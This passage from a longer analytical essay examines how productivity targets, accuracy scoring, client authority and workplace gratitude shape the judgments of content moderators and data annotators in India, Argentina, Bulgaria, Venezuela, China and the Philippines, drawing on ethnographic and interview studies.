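Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025), in *To let content be or not be*, studied moderators' decisions through in-depth interviews with 16 moderators in India. According to *Judgement call* (2025), a University of Queensland news release about the study, these moderators routinely got around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift and had to be at least 95 percent accurate. The posts came from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East.

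A moderator who reviews 1,500 items in eight hours has 19.2 seconds for each, or 16.8 if she takes an hour of breaks. In that time she has to look at the post, work out what it means, remember the relevant policy and click through the steps to carry out her decision. Someone who reads four words a second could read about 75 words in 19 seconds. That might cover the post and a few replies, but not the relevant pages of a guideline like Kirit's, so she has to work from memory.

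Other Indian moderators had even less time. Firstpost's *Indian Facebook content monitoring workers complain of low-pay, stress on job* (2019), a Reuters report, describes a team at the vendor Genpact in Hyderabad who reviewed nudity and pornography on Facebook and Instagram. On a busy day each moderator viewed 2,000 posts in eight hours, or one every 14.4 seconds, and one Genpact moderator said they had to be 98 percent accurate. A Facebook vice president said the company tracked handling time to learn whether it needed more reviewers and whether its policies were clear enough. She acknowledged that some older procedures may have made moderators feel pressured.

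Moderators who average 19 seconds per post can still think carefully about some posts. If 1,350 of the 1,500 posts are routine and take ten seconds each, the moderator has 15,300 seconds left for the other 150, or 102 seconds each, which is enough to reread a policy or ask a colleague. But this depends on most posts being easy. Software removes some of the clearest violations before any person sees them, so difficult posts may make up a larger share of what moderators review than of what is on the platform.

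She also has little to gain from spending the time that way. An accuracy target of 95 percent allows 75 mistakes in 1,500 decisions. If one post in twenty is morally difficult, she could get all of those wrong and still meet the target, provided she got everything else right. In practice she would also make some mistakes on easy posts, so she would need to get some of the difficult ones right. But a careless click on spam and a bad decision about a threat each count as one mistake, although the threat takes longer to judge. Unless the client weights serious errors more heavily, the sensible way to raise her score is to be quick and careful with the easy posts.

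The same arithmetic applies to moral disagreement. Suppose a moderator thinks bikini pictures are indecent and removes every one, against the policy. If she sees 30 in a shift, those removals make up 2 percent of her decisions, and she can still meet a 95 percent accuracy target if she makes few other mistakes. If she works on a queue of sexual content and sees 300, her accuracy can't exceed 80 percent. So an accuracy target can keep moderators from acting on a moral disagreement when it comes up often enough to lower their scores much. This may help explain why Samantha's company noticed its Indian team's decisions about sex, since moderators for a streaming platform presumably make such decisions often.

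### Choosing the quicker option

Chatterjee and colleagues analyze the decisions as sensemaking, the process by which people come to understand an unclear situation well enough to act on it. They find that moderators work under several policies and the industry's demand for efficiency, and that four processes influence the final judgment: recognizing patterns, subjective perceptions, sharing knowledge among moderators, and making the work process more efficient. Moderators apply what they learn from one decision to later ones.

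The examples in *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025), the researchers' article for general readers, are mostly about time. The article describes nobody who defied a policy because of religion or local custom, though subjective perceptions are the obvious way for upbringing or faith to affect a decision.

One moderator, a 28-year-old woman, reviewed audio for an Indian social media platform. She could end a live stream, remove a post or "de-rank" it, leaving it up but showing it to fewer people. She told the researchers she would never recommend de-ranking because it took too long. When they watched her work over a shared screen, they saw that de-ranking took four steps, while removing a post or ending a stream took two. She skipped content flagged for de-ranking, such as impersonations, so it often stayed on the platform until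 another moderator dealt with it.

Two extra steps could take enough time to give a moderator a reason to ignore the policy. If each step takes three seconds, de-ranking a post takes six seconds longer than removing it, almost a third of the 19.2 seconds available. Doing this 100 times in a shift would add ten minutes, enough time for her to handle 31 other posts at the average pace.

A way of saving time can be mistaken for a moral view. Someone who saw only her decisions might think she tolerated impersonation. Moderators on some other platforms saved time in the opposite way, by removing posts they should have de-ranked, and they might look unusually strict. Screen sharing let the researchers compare what the moderator said with what she did. She knew they were watching, but that would normally encourage people to follow the rules more closely.

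A supervisor told another moderator, who reviewed text and images, to make sure that no words highlighted in yellow remained on a profile. Software had picked out the words, and she removed them without considering the context. Chatterjee and colleagues add that the tools often separate a post from the conversation around it, which makes it hard to recognize a joke even for a moderator who wants to. This moderator's own morals hardly affected her decisions, which reflected the values of whoever compiled the list of words and of the supervisor who told her to treat a match as a violation. The invented insult about people from the coast might well survive such a check, since it contains no slur. A moderator from the coast could find it hateful and still leave it up because the software had not highlighted any of it.

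Over time, moderators also reduced long guidelines to their own lists of "dos and don'ts", which covered violations that seemed ethically unambiguous and were easy to remember. Local moral sense is more likely to have an influence here, because people differ over what seems unambiguous. The researchers don't trace any item on a list to a moderator's background. But a moderator who grew up thinking that insults to religion are plainly wrong, for example, might remember the rule against them and forget its exception for satire. She could then make the same mistake for months while believing she was following the policy.

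The paper describes moderators' decisions as driven more by plausibility than by consistency. A moderator looks for a decision that makes enough sense to let her move on to the next post, and she may not judge a similar post the same way tomorrow. Her job also depends on meeting her targets. One freelance moderator's work group received a message telling people who couldn't complete the targets that they "may leave". Under that pressure, a plausible decision is probably one that a quality analyst would accept, whether or not the moderator would defend it herself.

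Chatterjee and colleagues describe the training as vague, which is hard to reconcile with Sabrina Ahmad's praise for training. The two studies may have covered different firms. Sana Ahmad found that contracts vary a good deal, and the moderators in the later study included freelancers and people working for Indian platforms. But even excellent training wouldn't have made de-ranking quicker.

### Do targets remove local moral sense or hide it?

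Moderators who have no time to think might simply apply the rule, so that their own morals matter less, or they might fall back on their first reaction, so that their morals matter more. The second possibility is plausible given the psychology mentioned earlier, in which people judge quickly and find reasons afterward. But a quick reaction doesn't have to come from a moderator's own morals. After seeing thousands of nude pictures, she may know the client's rule so well that she recognizes a violation immediately.

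In *Commercial Content Moderation (CCM)*, a doctoral thesis by an employee of the Indian outsourcing firm Wipro, Kataria (2026) found that moderators get used to simple but disturbing posts that they see repeatedly, and that their performance then becomes steadier. Complex or unfamiliar posts overload them, partly because they have to look for information. Speed should therefore do little harm to judgments about a familiar kind of violence, but much more to judgments about a joke from another country.

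Getting used to disturbing posts may also weaken the feelings behind quick moral reactions. The Siasat Daily's *The Indian women who watch Internet’s worst content so AI can moderate* describes a moderator named Murmu who soon stopped being shocked by the images, though she still had nightmares at times. "In the end, you don't feel disturbed – you feel blank," she said. She may still believe that what she sees is wrong, but disgust can hardly guide her decisions if she no longer feels it.

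The yellow words fit the idea that targets remove the moderator's morals from the decision. The bikini pictures show that moderators can still apply local morals in an industry with strict scoring, but not that speed strengthened those morals. The moderators who removed the pictures might have done the same with an hour to think, or been even stricter, since they would have had time to find reasons for their convictions. Targets probably affect some posts differently from others. When the software or a well-learned rule supplies an answer, a hurried moderator will probably accept it. Otherwise, she has only her first impression and what she remembers of the policy.

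Her reasons would be as hard to recover afterward as those of the Manila moderator who took down the nude picture of Trump. If her decision happened to match the policy, nobody would have a reason to ask about them.

An experiment could show which effect of the targets is stronger. Moderators in India and the United States would judge the same posts under the same guideline, with 19 seconds for some posts and no limit for others. The two countries' decisions should differ more under the time limit if targets make people rely on local moral sense, and less if targets make them apply the rule mechanically. Comparing only moderators from one office wouldn't be enough, because colleagues who share an intuition would agree at any speed.

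Chatterjee and colleagues recommend rulebooks that moderators can consult quickly, separate queues for each type of violation, and the same number of steps for every enforcement action. Equalizing the steps could also help platforms learn why moderators leave some violations alone. If the audio moderator began to de-rank impersonations once it took two steps, the extra steps had probably stopped her before. If she still left them alone, it would be worth asking whether she thinks impersonation is wrong.

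## Buenos Aires and Sofia: annotators who asked what the client would want

Unlike moderators, who know that a post will stay up or come down, annotators often don't know what their labels are for, so they have less to go on when the guideline doesn't cover a case. In June and July 2019, researchers for *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* watched annotators at a firm in Buenos Aires and another in Sofia deal with such cases. People at both firms tended to ask what the client would want, sometimes instead of what the picture showed. Since they seldom met the client, they were guessing what the client or the client's users would want.

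### Two impact sourcing firms

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang chose firms with ordinary managers over online marketplaces because a clear hierarchy would make it easier to trace a label to whoever decided on it. They also expected conflicts over power to be more noticeable among vulnerable workers, whom both firms recruited as a social mission.

The firm in Buenos Aires employed about 200 data workers at its office there, mainly young people from slums and other very poor neighborhoods. It gave them steady salaries and benefits, which is unusual in annotation. But it paid the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour, which left them far below the poverty line in a year of roughly 54 percent inflation. The Sofia firm had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East. It paid the freelancers by the picture, or sometimes by the annotation. Most were satisfied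 with the rates but wanted steadier work.

The 24 interviews included six people in Buenos Aires and eleven in Sofia. The others were managers at annotation firms in Iraq, Kenya and India, and staff of a Berlin company that buys labeled images. Of the six in Buenos Aires, two did annotation but also had senior duties, and the rest were a team leader, a quality analyst, a project manager and the founder. The study is therefore better evidence of how the Buenos Aires firm wanted people to think than of what its most junior workers thought.

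### Agreeing on a scratch

A Spanish client sent the Sofia firm photographs of damaged cars. Annotators chose the damaged part from a list, drew an outline around the damage, and classified its type and severity, using categories that the client asked the researchers not to publish. Eva, the founder (all names are pseudonyms), believed the pictures would train an app for reporting damage to insurers. Ali, who briefed the five annotators and checked their work, said "I don't ask about this" and didn't know what the labels were for.

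If the outlines were poor or the annotators labeled similar damage differently, Ali called them into the office to work on the problem together. Eva said that problems came from two people interpreting the same picture differently, and seldom from laziness. The remedy was "the standardization of everyone's understanding."

Rating the severity of damage is closer to a moral question than marking where a scratch ends, because a driver and an insurer may want different ratings. An annotator who thought insurers cheated their customers might be tempted to call a dent severe, but only if she knew an insurer would use the label. A client who keeps the purpose vague can therefore prevent a moral disagreement without overruling anyone.

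### Guessing what the client would value

A team in Buenos Aires had much more freedom. A large local corporation had given several annotation firms the same test and planned to hire the one that did best. The test was to count the vehicles in footage from a gas station and sort them into categories the team had to invent.

Three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst sat down with the first hour of video. They started with categories for cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pickups, SUVs and semi-trucks. They wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed a category of their own. Several worried that they didn't know what the client expected. "We are not really used to this kind of ambiguity," said Elisabeth, the reviewer. Nati, the quality analyst, explained how they coped: "We try to guess what the client would value the most."

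Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, describe what is probably the same project. Of the projects they observed at the firm, it was the only one in which workers helped create the categories. The client wanted the category names in "neutral Spanish", free of Argentine idioms, so the workers and managers also debated which words the client would consider neutral.

Guessing what the client needed was a sensible way to do this job, because no list of vehicle types is correct in itself. A company planning truck parking needs a different list from one selling motorcycle oil. The firm was also competing for a contract, which gave everyone an unusually strong reason to think about the client. Nati hoped to offer the client quality measurements so that it would "buy more hours from us." Nobody in the gas station project had to make guesses that have more to do with values,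 such as whether the client would find a joke cruel.

Elisabeth recalled that on an earlier project she had been sure she had interpreted the client's instructions correctly, until the client said the work was all wrong. She concluded that "I had been wrong all along." Max Breen, by contrast, lost his argument over blackface and still believed that the policy was wrong. Elisabeth may have misread the instructions, in which case she was right to change her mind, but someone who always treats the client's correction as proof of her own error will never notice when the client is wrong.

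### Seven "ethnicities"

In the third project, back in Sofia, annotators classified people in photos. The client, a local computer vision company, sent everyday personal photos, including selfies, family groups and a child holding a cat. Eva said the photos were for training a facial recognition model. The client emailed annotators instructions to draw a box around each face and label it as male or female, then as a baby, a boy or girl, a man or woman, or an old man or woman, with old age starting at 65. They also had to choose one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican.

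The list mixes nationalities with much broader groups and has no "other" category. None of the seven labels clearly describes someone from the Middle East, so the annotators would have had trouble labeling many of their own relatives.

The researchers repeatedly asked how anyone could assign such labels from a photograph. Ali seemed surprised by the question. He enlarged a face and pointed to the skin around the eyes, presumably to show wrinkles that the researcher could hardly see. "Everything is clear!" he said. None of the annotators had asked him any questions about this project. The annotator who added keywords to the pictures found most of them "pretty obvious" too.

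The doubts came from people higher up. Eva called the project controversial and thought the firm should raise moral questions about such work, but she didn't expect clients to spend time or money on them. Anna, an intern assessing the firm's social impact, suspected that clients would prefer a vendor "that doesn't ask too many questions." She also thought the firm lacked the words to explain the problems with race and gender categories to refugees, and she had never heard a refugee ask about them. Eva's misgivings did not visibly affect the labels. When the firm was unsure, she said, "we usually obey everything that they say," because the client's interpretation was usually the one that made sense.

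### Symbolic power

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang explain all three projects by how the firms organized the work. Clients turn their business needs into instructions, annotators learn in briefings to read those instructions the same way, and reviewers correct any remaining differences. Elisabeth said she took questions she couldn't answer to the team leader, who could pass them to the quality analysts, who could ask the client. At both firms, annotators sent questions upward more often than they settled them among themselves. When the researchers asked what "quality" meant, people at both firms and the managers elsewhere said in various ways that it meant doing what the client expects.

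The researchers explain why so few workers minded using the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose a way of classifying the world that other people accept as legitimate and natural. It depends on people granting someone the right to define things and then forgetting that the definitions could have been different. Bourdieu calls such definitions arbitrary, meaning that they serve the interests of whoever is in charge, not that they are random. The annotators in Sofia accepted that the client knew best and saw the client's categories as plain facts about faces.

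The theory fits Elisabeth well but is harder to test on Ali. The researchers had expected conflict and found little, which they explained by saying that the imposition had succeeded. If we read workers' objections as evidence that the client is imposing a category, and their silence as evidence that the imposition has worked, then nothing workers do could count against the theory.

The annotators may already have shared some of the client's categories. Most people sort faces into men and women, or young and old, without a client telling them to. Refugees from the Middle East are much less likely to have arrived in Bulgaria with "Afroamerican" as their word for a Black face, or with a habit of telling Koreans from Japanese. A researcher could find out which categories the annotators already used by asking them to describe the pictures before they saw the client's list. The client had asked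 for something similar, five keywords of the annotator's own choice for each picture. If annotators often chose keywords for sex and age but hardly ever for ethnicity, that would suggest they brought the first two distinctions with them and took the third from the client.

Language is another problem, because most of the Sofia annotators spoke low to intermediate English and one answered through a colleague. Some oversimplified their answers. Ali, whose English was among the weakest, may have said the work was easy because he lacked the English to express his reservations. He also ran the project and had reason to present it as going smoothly. The researchers partly addressed the language problem by asking people to demonstrate their work, and Ali's confident search for wrinkles is better evidence than what he said.

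Workers in Buenos Aires could object when something mattered to them. According to Miceli and Posada, one client wanted pictures of workers' and their relatives' identity documents to train a system for detecting fakes. The workers were uneasy and asked questions, and managers had to persuade them that nobody would misuse the documents. The workers had also organized to win permanent jobs with fixed salaries, and in 2019 they were negotiating for remote work and better health coverage. Since they were willing to bargain with their employer, fear doesn't fully explain why they didn't argue about categories. They may have come to see the categories as natural, as Bourdieu's theory predicts, or they may not have cared much which vehicles a client counted as SUVs.

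### Is it the annotator's bias or the client's power?

The researchers mainly dispute the view that bad labels come mostly from biased annotators. Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, illustrate the disagreement with Facebook's "real name" policy. In 2015, Facebook's software failed to recognize the names of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans as real, and the company canceled their accounts. Someone looking for bias would say the training data contained too few such names and add more, while someone looking at power would ask who gets to decide what a real name is and whether Facebook needs the policy at all.

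For the opposing view, Miceli and colleagues quote Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2019), who argue that workers' extreme opinions can distort labels and that reducing this bias is "crucial in reducing noisy labels." They reply that such research assumes that the data has one true answer, that workers are free enough to depart from it, and that workers' own judgment harms quality. Based on their interviews, they doubt the second assumption most, because underpaid workers who can lose their accounts for ignoring instructions have little freedom to depart from the expected answer.

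Part of this dispute arises because the two sides look at different things. Researchers who study annotator bias usually give many people the same instructions and compare their answers. Any differences must come from the workers or chance, and the effect of the instructions stays hidden because everyone received the same ones. If a guideline has no category for people from the Middle East, every annotator will leave them out, and agreement will look excellent. An ethnographer can see the guideline and the corrections but may miss differences between workers. The Buenos Aires and Sofia study, for example, didn't measure how much individual annotators' labels still differed.

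Each side is probably right about some projects. Röttger and colleagues found close agreement only under detailed rules, so annotators' own views are likely to matter most where the guideline is brief and nobody reviews the answers. Even where those views shape the answers, it seems unfair to blame only the annotators, because a client who sends out a vague guideline has chosen to leave the judgment to people it doesn't know.

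### Instructions that come with a threat

Miceli and Posada tested the argument on work with more moral content. They collected 210 instruction documents and conducted 55 interviews, most of them with workers at the Buenos Aires firm or on three online platforms used by Venezuelans. Their title borrows "dispositif", Michel Foucault's term for an arrangement of words, habits and objects that exercises power. Here the arrangement includes the instructions, the managers and the drop-down menus.

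One task required workers to sort faces as White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, or Indian, and to use "ambiguous" only for faces they couldn't place. Many of the Latin American workers said the American categories made no sense to them. Definitions of hate speech were often based on the groups that US law protects, which leaves out caste and economic class. In a task about racist images, one picture showed cartoon figures in kippahs inside an oven. Miceli and Posada considered it clearly antisemitic, but the client had told workers not to count such content as racist.

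Gonzalo, who labeled hateful posts on one of the platforms, said that the client would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, though a Latino would read it differently. He knew that the client would mark him wrong if he relied on his own reading.

Gonzalo's case strengthens the evidence for the client's power but weakens the evidence for symbolic power, because he hadn't come to see the client's definition as natural and could say exactly where it departed from his own. His pay is enough to explain why he might still follow it. Platform workers in Venezuela earned about $20 a week on average, and they put the national minimum wage at around $1 a month. Instructions warned that people who gave poor answers would lose access to the task and get nothing. One document told workers "We value your individual opinion" but ended by threatening to ban anyone who gave low-quality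 responses.

The platforms' software judged quality by showing workers the same item again to see whether they repeated their answer, by comparing their answers with gold labels, and by comparing them with the most common answer among other workers. The last check gives a worker reason to guess what her colleagues will say, whatever she or the client thinks. Workers wrote guides for one another in Spanish, partly because the official instructions were in English or badly translated, and many of these guides helped people stay close to the majority. A client may therefore mistake high agreement about hate speech for many independent judgments when some of the workers had read the same tips.

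When annotators try to imagine what the client wants, the client may itself be guessing what its own customer wants. Dean, an engineer at a German computer vision company that orders labels, told the researchers, "Noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines." Asked where the guidelines came from, he said that his company translated its client's business requirements into labels.

### What later fieldwork adds

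Research in China has since found much the same definition of quality. In *Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training* (2024), Zhang, Yang and colleagues drew on 16 interviews and Zhang's nine weeks as an intern in an annotation center. Zimo, an annotator and reviewer, told them that "Accuracy means meeting clients' requirements." Some clients required 98 percent accuracy and others 99. Reviewers, quality inspectors and the client's own inspectors checked the work in turn. Workers also deferred to AI models' output, which people at the centers often treated as a possible standard for the right answer. An annotator who does this may be trying to match a model's answer instead of the client's.

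*The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training* (2025), a fuller account of the fieldwork, calls accuracy "performative", meaning that workers have to make ambiguous material look certain. Its findings agree with those of the earlier studies, but the studies are less independent than they look, since Yang worked on both projects in China and on the Sofia study, and Miceli joined the 2025 paper.

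Other recent work attributes more influence over the labels to annotators. *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, a 2025 article about labeling people's identities and clothing in images, argues that workers are far from impartial and bring biases into the data that go beyond right and wrong answers. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation research, notes that changing the demographic makeup of a group of annotators can significantly change a model's behavior, which suggests that clients don't fully control the labels.

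A worker may also think about someone other than the client. In *Annotating with care for care*, an essay from the German political foundation FES about annotators in a rural Chinese county, Zhang Na worries that a wrong label could send a traveler onto an impassable road. Her concern for the traveler would usually lead to the same label as the client's demand for accuracy, but the two would conflict if the client wanted the work done faster than she thought was safe.

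*The Consensus Trap* recommends that annotators help write the guidelines, and that platforms let them refuse projects that conflict with their community's values without lowering their ratings. Being able to refuse would help Gonzalo more than Ali, who saw nothing to refuse. It might not help Carolina, a Venezuelan worker who told Miceli and Posada that she had to take whatever tasks the platform offered in her country, because she would still lose the pay for any task she refused.

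## Annotation offices in India and the Philippines: discretion, counting and moral justification

Annotators with a salary or a steady contract have a more dependable income than Carolina did, which might make them more willing to dispute a guideline. They also have more to lose, including a supervisor's good opinion and perhaps a career.

Two studies of annotators in India and one in the Philippines contain little moral content because the workers mostly labeled roads, groceries and requests for plumbers. But the studies describe in detail how the workers judged the job itself: whether it was fair, what they owed their employer and where it might lead. That differs from judging whether an insult is hateful, and a worker's views on the two can differ. For example, she may think her employer generous but the guideline wrong.

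### Learning what a guideline means

*Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022) draws on video interviews with 25 annotators in India, ten people who managed annotation work in several countries, and twelve who built AI systems from labeled data. Most of the annotators had marked up images for self-driving cars. All 25 had degrees in engineering or technology, and more than half had hoped that annotation would lead to a job as an AI engineer. Employers encouraged this hope. They tested applicants' programming, though none of the 25 ever had to program at work, and one interviewer asked an applicant which self-driving cars he liked. Only one of the 25 had moved into data science, thanks to online courses rather than his annotation experience.

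New annotators usually spent two weeks learning the software. They learned the guideline at the start of each project, when a team leader spent a few days explaining the data and the client's requirements. Companies in a hurry sometimes skipped this step, and people who joined midway learned by sitting next to someone experienced. A quality analyst checked the labels at the end of each day. Annotators started the next morning by fixing their mistakes, and this work didn't count toward that day's target. Targets also rose once most people could meet them, in one woman's case from 30 images a day to 65. Annotators therefore learned what a rule meant partly by watching the person next to them and partly by having to fix the labels they got wrong.

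A client could also add a rule after the annotators had finished. One man described a project in which his team labeled the grass beside a road. The client rejected the work because they hadn't separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction the original guideline didn't mention. He objected that the two were hard to tell apart in some seasons. He also argued that the distinction sometimes didn't matter, because a self-driving car keeps at least 30 centimeters from any object it detects and would never reach the grass behind a fence. His objections were dismissed as laziness.

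The annotator had made a claim about the content, but the response was a judgment of him as an employee, so nobody had to find out whether he was right. Annotators with a daily target do benefit from simpler categories, though, and a manager may struggle to tell a good argument for less work from an excuse. An objection that would create more work, such as a request to add caste to a definition of hate speech, would be a better test of whether clients listen, because nobody could call it lazy.

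Other annotators complied without being convinced. One said that her team labelled any object that fitted none of the categories "no class", but that this "doesn't means it's right" and the criteria were up to the client's liking. Like Gonzalo, she could apply a category without believing it was correct. Wang and colleagues found that annotators rarely questioned the power of managers and clients over how annotators understood the data. Only one reported a suggestion that a client had adopted, for a magnifying-glass icon in the software.

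As in Buenos Aires, only problems that team leaders and quality analysts couldn't solve went to the client, so most objections had little chance of reaching anyone who could change a rule. The people who ordered the labels knew little about who the annotators were or how they worked. Only one of the twelve worked for a company that told annotators how their labels had improved its model.

### How offices count a good label

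For the ethnography *Making Data Work Count*, a researcher who spoke the local languages and had done annotation herself spent 160 hours between June and August 2022 watching annotators in two offices in smaller Indian cities and towns. She talked with 30 annotators, eight team leaders and seven managers. The study isn't fully independent of the interviews, because Ding Wang worked on both.

In practice, these offices treated a label as good if no checker changed it. Whenever a checker replaced an annotator's answer, the office recorded the original as her error, and later used these errors to calculate an accuracy rate. This method doesn't account for items with two reasonable answers or for checkers' mistakes.

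The offices measured speed just as closely. One team leader told annotators that they could go to lunch only if they had completed 25 items an hour. Another team checked customers' bills for shops without cashiers when the software's result was uncertain. Its work arrived too unevenly for an hourly target, so a daily report compared each annotator's average time per task with a figure agreed with the client, and showed the result in green or red.

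Managers rated each annotator from 1 to 4 by combining speed, accuracy and attendance with a "goodwill" score. Goodwill covered compliance, flexibility, helping teammates and how often she asked for time off. Some of these are real virtues in a colleague, but because compliance counted, an annotator who kept questioning a rule could expect a lower goodwill score even if her questions were good. The ethnography doesn't describe anyone who lost points this way. Workers who think such a score unfair also have few outside protections. GIZ's *Engineered precarities* (2026), a report from the German development agency, describes efforts to deal with algorithmic management in the Global South as relatively new.

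The figures came out of bargaining. Before a project began, annotators tried a sample of the data to see how many items they could finish in an hour. On one mapping project they arrived at 50, but the client wanted 60 to 70. A senior manager complained that clients ignored how fatigue keeps people from working at their first-hour pace all day.

In these negotiations, the vendor's managers resisted high targets while asking the same clients for more work. In the cashierless shop project, the vendor checked every label at its own expense and reported an accuracy of 99.5 percent. A manager admitted that the client was "not that focussed on quality" at the time, but he hoped it would later pay for dedicated checkers. Some of the pressure for uniform labels therefore came from the vendor's sales plans. In Buenos Aires and Sofia, people attributed such pressure to what the client wanted, but here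 the vendor was stricter than the client had asked.

### Where annotators still use discretion

The annotators used their own judgment throughout the day, often together. They tilted their screens toward a neighbor to ask whether a shopper was taking an apple or putting it back, or whether two products with different color names were the same. In one case, an adult was shopping with three children who ran between the aisles grabbing things, and the adult took some of them out again. Three or four annotators divided up the videos, each following one child, and then decided together whether the bill was right.

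The office's records listed only one annotator for each answer. The time the others spent helping with the bill didn't count toward their own targets. Helping might improve their goodwill scores, but it would be recorded as good character and not as part of how the team reached the answer. Someone who later examined the data would see one person's judgment and no sign that the team had discussed it.

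Annotators' discretion also went uncounted when they decided not to answer. Teju, who matched products for an online shopping client, couldn't tell whether one item was a film or a video game. Her colleagues took turns reading the description, but none of them was sure. One of them, Ram, advised her to click "Skip Task" rather than risk a wrong answer, saying, "If our accuracy drops, they will call for a meeting and lecture us!" A team leader on the same project mentioned a target of 250 products a day, which leaves less than two minutes for each in an eight-hour day, and Teju had already spent time on this one.

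*Making Data Work Count* treats such skipping as a loss, because the client sent people the products that its software couldn't match with confidence. The scoring therefore discouraged the judgment the client was paying for. But skipping can also be the honest choice. If nobody can tell a film from a game, a forced answer is only a guess, while a skipped item could show the client that the description is unclear. Whether it does depends on how the client handles skipped items, which the ethnographer couldn't observe from the annotation office.

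Skipping would matter more for hate speech. The worker from the coast was outvoted on the burglary insult, but a researcher with the original labels could still find her answer. If she had skipped the post to protect her score, her answer would not have been recorded. The dataset would also overstate the annotators' agreement, because the posts they found hardest would be missing.

### How AllDone made the arrangement feel right

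The Indian studies describe annotators who worked for vendors and had little contact with clients, so they reveal little about gratitude toward a client. *Working Algorithms* (Shestakofsky, 2018) describes a company that was both client and employer. The company, which Shestakofsky calls AllDone, was a San Francisco startup whose website helped people find plumbers, tutors and other local services. He joined as an intern in 2012 and stayed for 19 months, eventually managing operations and writing many of the instructions that contractors in the Philippines followed.

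These roughly 200 contractors, mostly college-educated women, worked from home. They matched customers with sellers, wrote descriptions of services, checked sellers against a sex offender registry and removed profiles that broke the site's guidelines. Their instructions were supposed to leave no room for interpretation. They earned an average of $2.50 an hour, or about $78 for an average 31-hour week.

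Some people in San Francisco felt uneasy about this. An engineer said he "felt bad" about sending the contractors an annoying task that his own team could have done. Shestakofsky felt guilty about work he considered mind-numbing. Carter, the company's president, wrote to his staff that when he thanked people for "writing thousands of blurbs for $2.50/hr", they thanked him.

Shestakofsky's later article, *Cleaning up data work* (2024), argues that managers and contractors worked together to "clean up" this morally questionable arrangement. Managers emphasized fun and friendship, which obscured large inequalities. The contractors presented the Americans as benevolent patrons and themselves as grateful "clients" (a patron's dependents). This encouraged the managers to feel responsible for them.

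According to the dissertation, AllDone's recruitment site for the Philippines called the company "a community and a family", while its welcome message to new staff in San Francisco said, "We're a professional sports team, not a family." When managers visited the Philippines, they went strawberry picking with contractors, held parties and asked about hobbies and relatives, but usually avoided asking about the work. Carter told the guests in Tagalog that he loved them. Contractors made banners, scrapbooks and birthday videos for the founders. Many called the job a blessing, and one thanked the founders on behalf of "many lowly people like me."

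Both sides also talked about opportunity. Managers asked contractors how AllDone had changed their lives, and Carter repeated the stories to the San Francisco office. The stories held a good deal of truth. A nurse had quadrupled her salary, and a man who had worked in the Middle East for ten years could now live at home. Many contractors preferred the job to night shifts in a call center, and only a handful left each month. In an anonymous company survey, they rated their willingness to recommend AllDone to a friend at 9.5 out of 10.

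Shestakofsky doesn't try to establish whether the affection was sincere. As an American manager who didn't understand Tagalog, he was poorly placed to hear what contractors said among themselves. But expressing gratitude could help the contractors even if it was calculated. When engineers began to automate tasks that occupied nearly half of the contractors, Carter and the chief executive spent months looking for another company that would take these workers on. In the end, most of them got other work at AllDone. Shestakofsky thinks the emotional bonds formed during the visits were an important reason the managers felt obligated to them.

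However, the contractors had no right to that help, which depended on how their managers felt. AllDone's leaders had tried to encourage the same family culture among ten contractors near Las Vegas, who answered customers' calls. Less than a year after Shestakofsky left, the company dismissed them and moved their work to a new office in Utah. In a UC Press interview, he said that some workers who had contributed crucially to AllDone's success soon found that the company no longer had a place for them.

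The friendship did not change how the company divided its money. All 20 employees in San Francisco had some shares in the company, but very few of the other workers did, according to Penn Today's *‘Behind the Startup’ looks at venture capital and inequality*. Wesleyan University's *In a New Book, Alumnus Examines Venture Capital’s Impact on Startups* reports that the contractors in the Philippines and Las Vegas made up 92 percent of the workforce and had no health insurance or retirement contributions from the company. The Filipinos also had no proof of employment, which made it harder for them to get credit. Investors later valued AllDone at more than $1 billion.

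A marketing manager told Shestakofsky that AllDone could pay the Filipinos twice as much and they still wouldn't be as happy if it didn't treat them well. He may have been right that kindness mattered a great deal to them, but the company didn't have to choose between kindness and better pay.

### A rule that protected AllDone's revenue

Almost all this moral talk was about the workers' own job, though some of the work required moral judgments about other people. AllDone had begun charging sellers each time they offered to do a job for a customer. Many complained that they had to pay before they knew enough about the job, and one attorney called the service "a rip-off". The company then let sellers ask customers questions for free, but some used the questions to pass on their phone numbers and avoid the fee. When software filtered out the numbers, sellers spelled them out in words.

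AllDone therefore had Filipino contractors read every message before it went out, and edit or delete any that broke the guidelines. They had to judge whether a seller was trying to cheat, which software did badly. Shestakofsky describes the sellers' anger and the company's interest in its revenue, but not what the contractors thought of the rule. They might have regarded a hidden phone number as dishonest, or as a fair response to a fee that many sellers thought unreasonable. A contractor could have been sincerely grateful to AllDone and still sympathized with the sellers whose messages she deleted.

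### Does gratitude discourage objections?

Someone who regards a job as a gift might feel ungrateful criticizing its rules. In a company survey, a few contractors criticized colleagues who "forget to show how thankful they are". Shestakofsky writes, citing Ann Swidler and Susan Watkins's research on aid organizations in Malawi, that deference can make people less likely to tell leaders unwelcome things. He adds that AllDone's American managers generally appreciated this deference. Carter often contrasted the Filipinos' gratitude with the San Francisco staff's willingness to complain.

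This evidence supports only the claim that contractors seldom complained to visiting managers in person. They complained in other ways. Some asked for higher wages, shares or more challenging work. Their teams also sent the engineers requests for new features and software repairs, which the engineers long ignored. Shestakofsky recorded only one occasion when an engineer asked a Filipino team leader how to improve a tool. Filipino managers also answered many of the contractors' questions themselves, so few reached San Francisco. An engineer there might have taken the lack of questions as a sign of contentment.

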